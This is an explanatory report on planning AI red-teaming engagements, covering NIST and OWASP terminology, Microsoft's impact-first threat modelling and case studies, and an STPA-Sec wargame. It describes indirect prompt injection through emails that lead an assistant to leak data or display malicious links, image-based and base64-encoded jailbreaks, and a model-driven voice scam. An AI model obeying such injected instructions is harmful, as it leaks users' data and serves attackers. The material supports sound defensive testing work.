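# Scoping and threat modelling for AI red-teaming engagements

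## What an AI red team decides before testing begins

AI red teaming means testing an AI model or product by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user who runs into a failure. The name comes from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *red team*, defines a red team as an authorised group that imitates a possible adversary to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The term is broader in AI. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) counts any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system as red teaming, and says only that testers "often" use adversarial methods.

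Practitioners have not settled on one meaning of "AI red-teaming". Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and the research literature, found significant open questions about what the term covers, and drew up a bank of questions for planners to answer. An international specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, is meant to supply common definitions and planning methods but was still in development in early 2026.

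An engagement is one red-teaming assignment with a target, a time period, a team and agreed rules. Much depends on its plan, which records which harms the team is looking for, whose behaviour it will imitate, which parts of the system it may touch, how much access it starts with, what will count as success and what its members are allowed to do.

### The decisions in the plan

In a guide to red-teaming tools, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of a company that provides its staff with an email assistant. The assistant runs on a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. It can read, write and send mail, and look up private company data. An attacker who knows a little about the assistant sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and mails company data to the attacker. This scenario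 is a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack a system, what they want, how they could get it and what harm would follow.

Impact is the harm that results if an attack succeeds or a failure occurs. Here, the impact would be that the company's finances or customer list become public. An asset is something worth protecting, such as the customer list or the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer wrote for it.

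The threat actor is the person, group or system whose behaviour the red team imitates. In the example it is an outside thief. It could also be an employee trying to find out a colleague's salary, or a salesperson with no bad intentions who asks the assistant to tidy an inbox and loses a contract. CSET points out that a tool for tricking the assistant into leaking data will not fully capture the risk that the assistant destroys something on its own while serving a well-meaning user.

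The scope of an engagement defines what the team may test, which harms it looks for, and what it leaves out. A company testing an AI assistant might include the assistant and its mail connection but exclude the payroll system. The attack surface is the set of points within that scope where an attacker can put something in or get something out. Here, those points are incoming messages, attachments, and the replies the assistant drafts. A trust boundary is a line where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the owner trusts to different degrees. One such boundary lies between a stranger's email and the employee's request, both of which the assistant reads.

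Attackers exploit that line with prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when a customer types such text into a company chatbot, and indirect when the text sits in content that the model reads, as in the booby-trapped email. NIST attributes the weakness to the way these applications send data and instructions to the model through the same channel. The danger grows when the product is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools. An assistant that only summarises mail can mislead its reader, but one that can send mail can also leak a file without the user doing anything.

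The attacker's level of access needs careful definition. NIST sorts attackers by what they can control. An attacker with query access can send requests to the model directly. One with resource control can alter documents, web pages or other material that the model will read later. Stronger attackers can change the training data or the model's parameters. Attackers' knowledge of the system also varies, from full (white-box) to almost none (black-box). A stranger who can only send mail to the company has resource control but no query access, while an employee has query access from the first day. A red team that types its attacks into the assistant's chat window tests what the employee could do and learns much less about what the stranger could do.

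Planners also decide how much the team must learn through reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target before attacking it. For example, the team might read the vendor's help pages to learn which mailboxes the assistant can open. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends instead giving the team insider credentials and detailed knowledge of the system when a test imitates the most capable attackers. It also suggests setting the team's size, its expertise and the length of the engagement, and agreeing how to treat weaknesses that the team spots but cannot exploit in the time available.

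Red teams describe their attacks as tactics, techniques and procedures, from the general to the specific. For the email assistant, the tactic might be getting data out of the company, the technique an indirect prompt injection, and the procedure the exact message and the order of steps.

The team has to define success before the first attempt. Suppose it sends the assistant 100 malicious emails. In 30 cases the assistant copies a planted customer record into a draft, and in 4 of those it sends the draft to an outside address. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 30% if the plan defined success as copying the record into a draft, or 4% if it defined success as sending that draft to an outside address. The team's permissions go into the rules of engagement, the written agreement that also covers scope, limits, legal protection and reporting. For this test, the agreement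 might restrict the team to dummy mailboxes.

### The model inside the product

A company that buys an email assistant gets a lot of ordinary software along with the model. Retrieval searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. Tools let the model act, for instance by sending a message. Databases hold records and their permissions, filters screen inputs and outputs, and all of it runs on servers.

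Any of these can fail while the model behaves as intended. The retrieval step may fetch a file that the employee has no right to see. A web page may display the model's output without checking it, or a program may run it as a command, which NIST lists among the common sources of weakness. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, reports that attacks that succeed against a bare model may not work on the finished product. It also warns that a team that ignores the filters, databases and cloud resources around the model will probably miss flaws that a real adversary would use. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) argues for testing the AI and the rest of the system together because attackers exploit the weakest link, whether or not it is AI.

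What to test depends on who hosts the model and whether the company trained it. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) separates three arrangements. A company that calls an established provider's model over the internet can leave the provider to secure its own network, but must still protect the access keys and control how its application displays the answers. A company that hosts a model itself must also keep intruders away from it. A company that has trained or fine-tuned a model (adapted it with further training) should have testers examine the training data and how likely the model is to reveal it.

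### Four questions from ordinary threat modelling

Software teams were modelling threats long before chatbots, and their method applies to AI red-teaming with little change. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains four questions whose wording developed between 2006 and 2014.

To answer "What are we working on?", the team needs a shared picture of the system, often a data flow diagram. For the email assistant, the diagram would show mail arriving, the model, the company database and mail leaving. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead a team to reopen everything that already exists.

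The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately broad, so an executive worried about a leaked customer list and an engineer who knows how the assistant handles attachments can both answer it without first agreeing on what counts as a threat.

A repair is one of several possible answers to "What are we going to do about it?" The owners can reduce a risk, remove the feature that causes it, accept it or pass it to someone else. For example, they might let the assistant draft messages to outsiders but not send them.

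"Did we do a good job?" covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the effort. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, which Shostack wrote with fourteen other practitioners, uses "a good enough job" instead. Shostack thinks this version helps beginners but draws attention away from the longer term.

A red team can supply evidence on what can go wrong and, once the defences are in place, on whether they work. It may also cover a gap in the method by testing how the parts of a product behave together. Shostack advises each team to concentrate on the part it is working on, and warns that the more of a system a team considers, the smaller the share of its analysis that anyone can act on. That is sensible for a developer with a deadline, but it can miss indirect prompt injection, where the mail reader, the model and the sending tool can each work as designed while the combination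 leaks data. The Manifesto also cautions that parts of a threat model may depend on one another. Somebody therefore has to look at the whole product, and a red team with a broad enough scope is well placed to do it.

### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark scores models on a fixed dataset, usually with automatic grading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, says in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automated tests offer scale and consistency, but warns that they can draw evaluators towards whatever is easy to score automatically. The guidance treats red teaming as a separate activity and does not cover it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, recommends automated tests to organisations short of time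 or expertise, but acknowledges that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

A benchmark could test three models on the same 500 malicious emails and rank the models by how often they follow the instructions in them. The company would still not know whether its own assistant, with its own database and mail rules, would give away customer records. A red team can study a failed attempt and change the next one. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure already defined harms. They say red teaming takes far more human effort but can find new kinds of harm, which may then go into new benchmarks.

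Red-teaming is often hard to distinguish from benchmarking in practice, because many red-teaming tools are structured as benchmarks. CSET examined 23 tools and related resources, 18 of which could run tests against a model directly. Some, such as NVIDIA's Garak, come with ready-made prompts and a fixed threat model. Others, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, provide a testing framework for which the team supplies its own data and code. A company that runs a ready-made tool and reports the attack success rate has mostly run a benchmark, under a threat model that the tool's makers chose.

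Penetration testing is closer to red teaming. Testers try to get around a system's security features under agreed constraints, usually aiming to find as many exploitable software flaws as time allows. A red team pursues a specific objective and can ignore flaws that do not help achieve it. The terms are not always used this way. NIST's *penetration testing* entry lists seven definitions, including one in which testers mimic real attacks and look for combinations of flaws, and Schellman uses "penetration test" and "AI red teaming" for the same service.

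*AI security testing*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that produces software security guidance, offers a more practical division. Conventional penetration testing would examine the email assistant's login page and servers. Performance validation would check that the model still meets its acceptance criteria, which can reveal tampering. AI security testing, which OWASP treats as part of AI red teaming, would simulate attacks such as the email with hidden instructions. A buyer can learn more about what will be tested from the written scope than from the name of the service.

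### Starting from the architecture or from the attacker

Planners also choose where to start testing. *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems*, by a consultant at the security company LevelBlue, distinguishes between testing that follows the system's design and testing that follows an adversary's goal.

| | Architecture-led | Threat-led |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The system's components and trust boundaries | An adversary's objective |
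| Main question | Where can this system fail? | What could an attacker achieve? |
| What the team needs | Design and data flow diagrams, component lists, system prompts, test accounts | Target objectives, the most sensitive data, intelligence on likely attackers, approved attack paths, a way to undo damage |
| What the owner receives | Findings for each component, with repairs | An account of the attack, its impact, and what the defenders noticed or missed |
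| Best suited to | New systems and those nearing release | Live, high-risk systems |

An architecture-led team would check each part of the email assistant against a list of standard threats, such as tampering and information disclosure. A threat-led team would pick a goal, such as getting one confidential file out of the finance director's mailbox, and chain together whatever worked. According to LevelBlue, a weak architecture-led test can run through a checklist without the testers understanding the product, and a weak threat-led test can produce one clever prompt that proves no meaningful risk.

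LevelBlue recommends that many organisations do the architecture-led work first and the threat-led work later. The company sells both, so its advice to buy both deserves some caution, but the order is reasonable. If a simulated attacker gets in through a basic weakness, the organisation has paid for an elaborate exercise to find what a simpler review would have found.

### What a result means

The threat model also determines how the team should judge its findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that the same language model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and that the second use is far riskier. An invented detail that is welcome in a short story could mislead a doctor. OWASP gives the example of a user who persuades a car dealership's chatbot to quote a price. The severity depends partly on whether the quote would legally bind the dealer. When a chatbot provides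 dangerous information, OWASP asks how easily the same users could find it elsewhere.

The harm from a failure also depends on who is using the system. In CSET's second example, a general chatbot gives false legal information to people who may have no legal training. They act on it, and a court may fine them. The same false answer does less damage in a law firm where a lawyer checks every reference. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an adversary elicits it deliberately. That seems right for offensive or distressing text, but it applies less well to stolen data, because the deliberate attacker is usually the one who can use it.

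These judgements reach the testers as written instructions, and the instructions affect the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 human exercises and 190 automated methods. Some instructions never stated what would count as harmful, while others set out taxonomies with criteria for each category. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers then rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five openly available models.

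Describing the harm very broadly or very precisely led to higher attack success rates than a description in between. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, and instructions with explicit definitions of harm were associated with lower ones. The attackers were language models, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown. Definitions are still worth keeping despite the lower rate, because without them two reviewers may disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Feffer and colleagues want red teams to publish their instructions alongside their results, because the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find.

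## Microsoft's AI red team: planning from the impact backwards

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to attack the company's own AI systems and report what it found. When the team plans an engagement, it first decides which harms would matter and then works back to the attacks or accidents that could cause them. Bullwinkel and colleagues explained this method in January 2025, along with the team's threat model and five case studies from its work.

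### From classical models to generative products

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the team's founder, recruited cybersecurity specialists, as Microsoft did for its other products' red teams. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers from across the company who studied the same technology for "responsible AI" problems, Microsoft's term for issues such as bias and harmful content.

The team first tested classical machine-learning models, which classify or score things rather than write text. Testers looked for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks, in which a small change to an input makes the model give a wrong answer. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar recalls that in 2016 researchers got an image-recognition system to mistake a panda for a gibbon, and that people in industry dismissed this because they did not think the principle applied to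 their own systems. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the company published a list of the ways machine-learning systems fail in 2019. A year later it worked with MITRE, a US research non-profit, and 11 other organisations on a matrix of attacks that grew into MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour.

Siva Kumar writes that the team's existing tools, taxonomy and processes stopped working when the team got access to OpenAI's GPT-4, before the public release of ChatGPT in 2022. The team had to reconsider what an attack was, who would carry one out and what damage could follow. It had mostly imagined skilled hackers and hostile states, but now it also had to imitate people with no technical skill who could cause harm by typing a request, and users who meant no harm.

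Microsoft released its AI-powered Bing Chat in February 2023, and its later "copilots" connected language models to tools, databases and other outside sources. In 2021 the red team concentrated on application security. Over the next three years it increasingly tested for harmful content, while still testing for data theft, leaked credentials and unauthorised code execution.

Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations, its word for engagements, on more than 100 products. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported 67 operations in 2024 alone, citing a Microsoft transparency report. If both counts use the same definition, most of the experience behind the paper came from a single year. Testing by hand could not keep pace with that volume, so the team wrote PyRIT, an open-source framework that generates attacks, runs them and scores the replies.

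### The parts of the threat model

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every attack or failure under the same headings. Their worked example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. It is simpler than the product in CSET's scenario because it does not send anything.

| Part | What the team records | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or complete application under test | A language model that summarises the user's mail |
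| Actor | The person whose behaviour the team imitates, hostile or not | A scammer |
| Tactic | A broad stage of the attack | Getting the scammer's text in front of the model |
| Technique | The method used at that stage | Indirect prompt injection |
| Procedure | The steps someone would need to reproduce the attack | Send the user an email with a hidden instruction to display a malicious link |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell the system's instructions from the user's data |
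| Impact | The harm that follows | Stolen data, or malicious software on the user's computer |

The paper does not name a tactic for this example, so that entry is a reading of the rest of the description.

The scammer still needs the user to click the link, and the harm depends on what is behind it, which the assistant doesn't control. A red team planning this test would have to decide where to stop. Getting a malicious link into the summary is enough to prove the weakness, but testing the model can't show whether employees would click on it.

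The headings rarely correspond one to one. An attack may combine several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and cause several kinds of harm, and one weakness may need more than one repair. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product team develops the repairs, so the procedure and the weakness have to be described clearly enough for engineers who did not take part in the test. In the email example, recording that the model treated part of a stranger's message as an instruction shows engineers where to look, whereas "the assistant displayed a bad link" does not.

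Impacts fall into two groups, security and safety. Security impacts include stolen or altered data and stolen credentials. Safety impacts concern illegal and harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, and the red team defines those categories with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. One threat model can cover both groups because the actor does not have to be an attacker. The actor could be a teenager who asks a chatbot for advice and gets a dangerous answer, a case that has no obvious place in a conventional security template that starts with an adversary.

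### Why impact comes first

The threat model diagram ends with impact because it follows the order of an attack: someone acts, a weakness lets them succeed, and harm follows. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend planning in the reverse order, starting from the possible harms, because an operation is then more likely to produce findings that matter outside the test. The team then sketches the paths that could lead to each harm.

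For the email assistant, the planners might start with malicious software on an employee's computer. For that to happen, the employee has to follow a link. The link has to appear somewhere the employee trusts, such as the assistant's summary, and a stranger's text has to reach the model that writes the summary. The red team can test each step, and the product team can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Planners who started from a list of prompt-injection techniques might instead get the assistant to write something rude. They would have found the same weakness, but the product's owner would have little idea why it mattered.

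The approach resembles loss-based analysis, which derives attacks from the losses an organisation cannot accept. It also affects the choice of technique, because a team aiming for a particular harm can take the easiest route to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, which usually need full access to the model. Real attackers seem to have reached the same conclusion. In one operation, the team combined reconnaissance, an indirect prompt injection and the running of generated code to get private user data out of an application, which a test of the model alone would not have achieved.

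Any capable system could cause more harms than a team can test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues use two questions to narrow the list.

The first is what the system can do. Larger models can often read text in encodings such as base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so an attacker may be able to hide a malicious instruction that way. A smaller model may not be able to read the encoding at all, and testing it for encoded attacks would probably waste the team's time. Microsoft's red team calls such a model "capability constrained" and applies the same reasoning to dangerous knowledge. A small model with only a rudimentary grasp of chemistry may not need to be tested for whether it can help with chemical weapons.

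When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 family of language models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions. That makes a model more helpful, but it may also make it easier to jailbreak (talk out of its safety training). Siva Kumar says the team has found larger models easier to jailbreak in general. Planners should be careful about using this as a rule of thumb, because it describes the models one company tested up to early 2025. A capability limit also lasts only until someone swaps in a better model, so a plan that leaves out encoded attacks because the model cannot read them should name the model version. The next team can then check whether the exclusion still applies.

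The second question is where the system is applied. The paper's creative-writing assistant and its summariser of patient records run on the same model, so a study of capabilities would give identical results for both, but their potential harms have little in common. Planners for the writing assistant might worry about hateful stories, while those for the medical product would want to know whether it drops an allergy from a summary or shows one patient's history to another. Microsoft similarly distinguishes business from consumer users, and says that specialised audiences such as healthcare need their own approach.

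How a product will be used also helps determine whether it gets central testing. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Microsoft says it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. Its red team carried out a little over 100 operations in 2025. The periods overlap only in part, and one operation can cover several products, but the red team evidently tests a minority of what Microsoft releases. It concentrates on new and high-impact technology. A separate "Sensitive Uses" review applies when a system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. All three criteria describe impacts rather than ways the system might be attacked.

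### Five published cases

The case studies in the paper show how far one threat model can stretch.

| Case | Actor | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based jailbreak of a model that reads pictures and text | Hostile user | Insufficient safety training | Illegal content |
| Automated scam built around a language model | Scammer | Insufficient safety training | The victim may lose money or have their identity stolen |
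| Chatbot used by someone in distress | Distressed user | Improper safety training | Possible damage to the user's mental health |
| Gender bias in an image generator | Average user | Model bias | Pictures that may reinforce stereotypes |
| Outdated component in a video-processing application | Hostile user | Server-side request forgery | Unauthorised privileges inside the system |

In the first case, the model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions were in a picture. The harm was the same either way. A team that treated "the model" as one item on the attack surface could have tested only the text box and concluded that the model was well behaved. Starting from the impact naturally leads testers to look for every route to it.

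In the scam case, the red team wanted to know whether someone could use the model to run a whole scam, whereas a benchmark might check whether the model refuses to write a fraudulent message. The team connected the model to ordinary speech recognition and speech generation software, creating a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A plan that considered only harm to customers would have left out this victim, who never chose to use the model. The case study is good evidence that a criminal could assemble such a system, but it reports no trial on real people, so it is weak evidence about how many people the system would fool.

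In the third case, which involved no attack, testers held long conversations with chatbots while playing people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or said they intended to harm themselves. Bad answers are hard to identify in these conversations. Microsoft's researchers were working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines with three components: the information needed to set up a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible harm to the user, graded by severity. The guidelines were unfinished when the paper came out, and the case study describes the method but gives no results for the chatbots.

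The fourth case also needs no hostile actor. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people by hand. One picture of a male boss proves nothing, since the model has to draw somebody, and even 50 can reveal only a fairly strong pattern. If the true share of male bosses were half, a sample of 50 would typically show between 36% and 64%. Rare failures are also easy to miss, since a fault that occurs once in a hundred attempts has only about a 40% chance of turning up in 50. Planners have to choose the number of repetitions based on the size of the effect they want to detect, and the paper does not explain why the team chose 50.

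The vulnerability in the fifth case was in media-handling software, so improving the model would not have fixed it. An application that used generative AI to process video relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling media files. That version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests to places the outsider cannot reach directly. A malicious video file could have given an attacker access to internal resources. The owners updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access.

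The template's headings came from computer security, and they fit benign cases badly. In the record for the distressed user, the team entered "defense evasion" as a tactic and role-play as a technique, but a grieving person is not evading any defences, and the role-play is something the tester does. Bullwinkel and colleagues invite other teams to take the parts they need, and a team that tests mainly for accidents could reasonably replace the tactics with a description of the user's situation.

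In three of the five cases, the weakness column attributes the failure to the model's safety training, which adds little beyond the fact that the model misbehaved. The video flaw, by contrast, has a standard name, a known cause and an obvious repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this difference. When a prompt produces harmful content, testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked or which other prompts would work too, and people may disagree about whether the output is harmful. Working backwards from impact helps a team find such failures but does much less to explain them.

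### Harms that nobody listed

A plan that starts from impacts will miss the paths to any harm its planners don't think of. The team's own history illustrates the danger. Security specialists listing impacts in 2018 would probably have included stolen data and fooled classifiers, but would have had little reason to include a chatbot that makes a suicidal person feel worse.

Bullwinkel and colleagues have a partial answer. They say the red team often explores unfamiliar capabilities before anyone has defined the associated harms, and helps define new harm categories and build tests for them. The scam case came from this work, after the team noticed that the newest models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots. But somebody still had to suspect that persuasion was dangerous. The answer is convincing only if the scope allows open-ended exploration, which a client who pays for a fixed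 list of impacts may not get.

There is now some evidence on how well the team predicts failures. In April 2025 it published a taxonomy of the ways AI agents fail, based largely on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. It revised the taxonomy after another year of engagements. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the year's findings confirmed some of the predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. The revision added seven categories. One covers attacks on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen; these agents had moved from research into real products since the first version. Another covers material that an adversary plants early in a long session and that skews the agent's later decisions.

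Experienced people with a year's notice missed seven kinds of failure that they later considered important enough to list, so a threat model for a new kind of product will almost certainly have gaps. But testing did expose the missed failures, which supports the paper's claim that red teaming can discover harms as well as check for known ones. For each category, Microsoft tells readers to ask whether the failure could occur in their own system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. It would be even more useful to know which of the original predictions were wrong, because other teams may still be spending time on them.

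The paper's second answer to doubts about coverage is human judgement. PyRIT can produce thousands of variations on an attack, and a language model can score the replies for hate speech or explicit sexual content. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automated scoring less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, and on several operations they needed specialists to assess material that neither they nor a model could. Language and culture raise similar problems. When the team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well from English, even though the later stages of training used only English. All four languages are widely written, and the team says less common ones need further work. Translating prompts may also not be enough, because what counts as harmful differs between political and cultural settings.

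These needs affect who should staff an engagement. Siva Kumar says that the team's members are fluent in 17 languages between them and include specialists in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology. Few companies could assemble such a group, but a smaller organisation can apply the same principle by choosing the impacts first and then asking who would recognise each one. If the product summarises patient records, at least one person judging the results should be a clinician. The plan should also protect testers, who may read a great deal of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting them step away when they need to and providing mental health support.

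Their third answer is to repeat the exercise. In a "break-fix cycle", a red team attacks the system, the developers repair it, and the red team attacks again. Microsoft used several such rounds on the Phi-3 models. One round is rarely enough because a repair can introduce a new problem, and no set of repairs will stop every attack on a language model. Microsoft's team therefore borrows the conventional security goal of making an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. That goal makes sense for a scammer, who can go elsewhere, but the distressed user is not weighing costs against gains, so there the developers have to make the bad reply less likely.

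The evidence for planning from impact is the team's own experience, which does not show that it works better than the alternatives. A fair comparison would give two similar teams the same product and the same number of days, have one start with impacts and the other with attack techniques, and have outsiders rate the findings without knowing which team produced them. The paper reports no such comparison. It also does not report how its five cases were chosen from more than 80 operations, how many operations found nothing serious, or how often a harm that the team had ruled out later appeared in a released product. The last figure would be the most informative, because it would measure what the method misses.

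Outside Microsoft, Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often speculate about threats without intelligence on real attackers. An impact-first plan is open to that criticism if nobody checks whether the imagined attacker exists. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report says that a group at Microsoft Research found "significant validity gaps" in commonly used red-teaming metrics and in evaluations where one AI system judges another. Such gaps can lead to unreliable conclusions about whether a system is safe.

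Planning from the impact backwards is still a sensible default. It takes little effort, planners have to state why a finding would matter, and an organisation with enough time can combine it with a technique-led checklist. The support for it comes from this reasoning and the experience of one busy team.

### Threat modelling before the red team arrives

In 2026 Microsoft published a good deal of advice on the planning that product teams should do themselves. In February it announced that it was adding AI threat modelling to its Secure Development Lifecycle, the security practices its engineers follow when building software. It explained that older threat models do not account for attacks such as prompt injection or training data poisoning.

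Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, published later that month, gives the fullest guidance. It tells teams to start with assets, the things worth protecting, and leave attacks until later. This is close to starting with impact, since an impact is harm to an asset, but it makes some harms easier to spot. The assets include users' safety, their trust in the system's answers, and the integrity of an agent's actions. Microsoft says teams often neglect abstract assets such as trust. It suggests asking early what the system should never do, and recommends rethinking any feature that a team cannot defend without unacceptable harm.

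The guidance treats accidents as seriously as attacks. A list of adversaries would omit users who overestimate a system's abilities, use its output for something its designers never intended, or accept a wrong answer because the design makes errors hard to see.

It also departs from a common way of ranking risks, multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft wants impact alone to set the priority and likelihood to shape the response. Frequent failures need automatic controls, while rare and severe ones may rely on human review. The reason is scale, since a failure that happens once in a million interactions will happen about a thousand times a day in a service that handles a billion daily. The argument is weaker for a small organisation. In an internal tool with a thousand uses a day, the same failure would happen about once in three years, and the tool's owner might reasonably deal with a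 more common, slightly milder problem first. A severe harm should still stay on the list, because its estimated likelihood may be badly wrong and an attacker can make a rare failure common by triggering it on purpose.

A shorter procedure, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, tells teams to map the system as it really works, including how it assembles its prompts, what it remembers and where a human has to approve an action. It acknowledges that the resulting controls add complexity, slow the system down and create work for the people who review logs and approvals.

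A red team usually arrives late. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) says that the most expensive safety failures the company sees almost always go back to design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough. For example, a product team might give an agent access to a tool without working through what could go wrong. By the time a red team finds the problem, most of the product exists, and fixing it means redesigning the product.

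Clarity, one of the two free tools Microsoft released in May 2026, is meant for that earlier stage. Engineers answer its questions about the problem they are solving before they write any code, and several AI reviewers look for failures from different angles. The tool stores the answers alongside the code and prompts the team to revisit the failure analysis when the description of the problem changes. A red team that inherits these records can see which harms the designers considered and spend its time on others.

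After an engagement, engineers can use RAMPART to turn a red team's finding into an automatic test that runs whenever the product changes, so that a repaired fault does not return unnoticed. Because a language model may behave differently each time, the test can run repeatedly and pass if enough of the runs are safe. Microsoft gives 80% as an example of a threshold. The choice of threshold, too, should start from the impact of a failure. 80% might be acceptable for an assistant that occasionally adopts the wrong tone, but for one that can send a customer list to a stranger, it would mean accepting a leak in up to one run in five.

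### Testers from outside the company

Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July 2026. In Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar argues that finding many of the most serious failures requires specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge, and that no internal team has all of it.

EXTRA has two parts. The first is a set of gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The University of Washington received $25,000 for Emily Tseng's work on AI safety and security (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU (2026) announced a gift of the same size for its Alignment Research Group. If the other laboratories received similar amounts, the gifts totalled around $450,000. The money is unrestricted, and Microsoft says that it does not want to steer the research towards product requirements. The laboratories are therefore free to study harms that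 Microsoft has not thought of. They are also not obliged to test Microsoft products, so the academic network is not a substitute for an independent assessment with a defined scope.

The second part is closer to red teaming itself. Microsoft is building a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who can join its operations when a test requires knowledge of a particular language, culture, technical field or type of attack. This addresses the weakness of impact-first planning more directly, if the outsiders join early enough. A Telugu speaker who joins after the planners have fixed the list of harms can test whether those harms occur in Telugu, while one who joins at the start can point out harms missing from the list.

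EXTRA adds to Microsoft's existing outside testing. According to the 2026 transparency report, Microsoft worked over the previous year with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government research institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute allow qualified government evaluators to examine its models and systems, including under attempts to misuse them or get around their safeguards.

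## A Carnegie Mellon wargame: deriving attacks from unacceptable losses

Microsoft's planners start from a harm and rely largely on experience to sketch the paths that could lead to it. STPA-Sec, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security, gives planners a fixed procedure for doing this. In March 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) presented a wargame in which both the attackers and the defenders of an AI system used STPA-Sec to plan.

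### From safety engineering to security

The parent method, STPA, comes from safety engineering, and engineers use it in aviation and on self-driving vehicles. Nancy Leveson of MIT originated it to account for accidents in which nothing breaks. Such accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components, as she explains in *STPA Handbook*. Theo Klein, an engineer on Google Maps, gives the example of a butter knife and an electrical socket in Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Both objects are perfectly reliable, but a person can still be hurt by putting the knife into the socket.

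William Young, who spent more than 31 years in the US Air Force, adapted the method to security with Leveson. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) argued that security and safety staff share the job of preventing operational, financial and mission losses. Young and Leveson shifted the analysis from the threat to the system structure that lets it succeed. This suits an organisation that can redesign its software but has no control over who attacks it.

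An analysis has four steps. The team first decides which losses it must prevent and which hazards could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who controls what, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out the scenarios that could cause those actions. The definitions below follow slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, and the examples apply them to the email assistant.

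| Term | Meaning | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome the organisation cannot accept | The customer list becomes public |
| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions | Customer records are in a message to someone with no right to see them |
| Unsafe control action | A command that leads to a hazard in a particular context | The assistant sends mail to an outsider while the draft contains customer records |
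| Loss scenario | The causes of the unsafe action | An attacker hides an instruction in an email, or the assistant confuses two contacts with the same name |

A misaddressed customer list does no damage if the recipient deletes it unread, but the company can't control that. Analysts therefore assume the worst about the outside world and try to prevent the hazard.

In the diagram, a controller is any person or program that gives commands and acts on feedback about what it controls. The employee controls the assistant, the assistant controls the mail system, and the assistant receives the contents of the mailbox as feedback. In these terms, a prompt injection is feedback that the assistant treats as a command.

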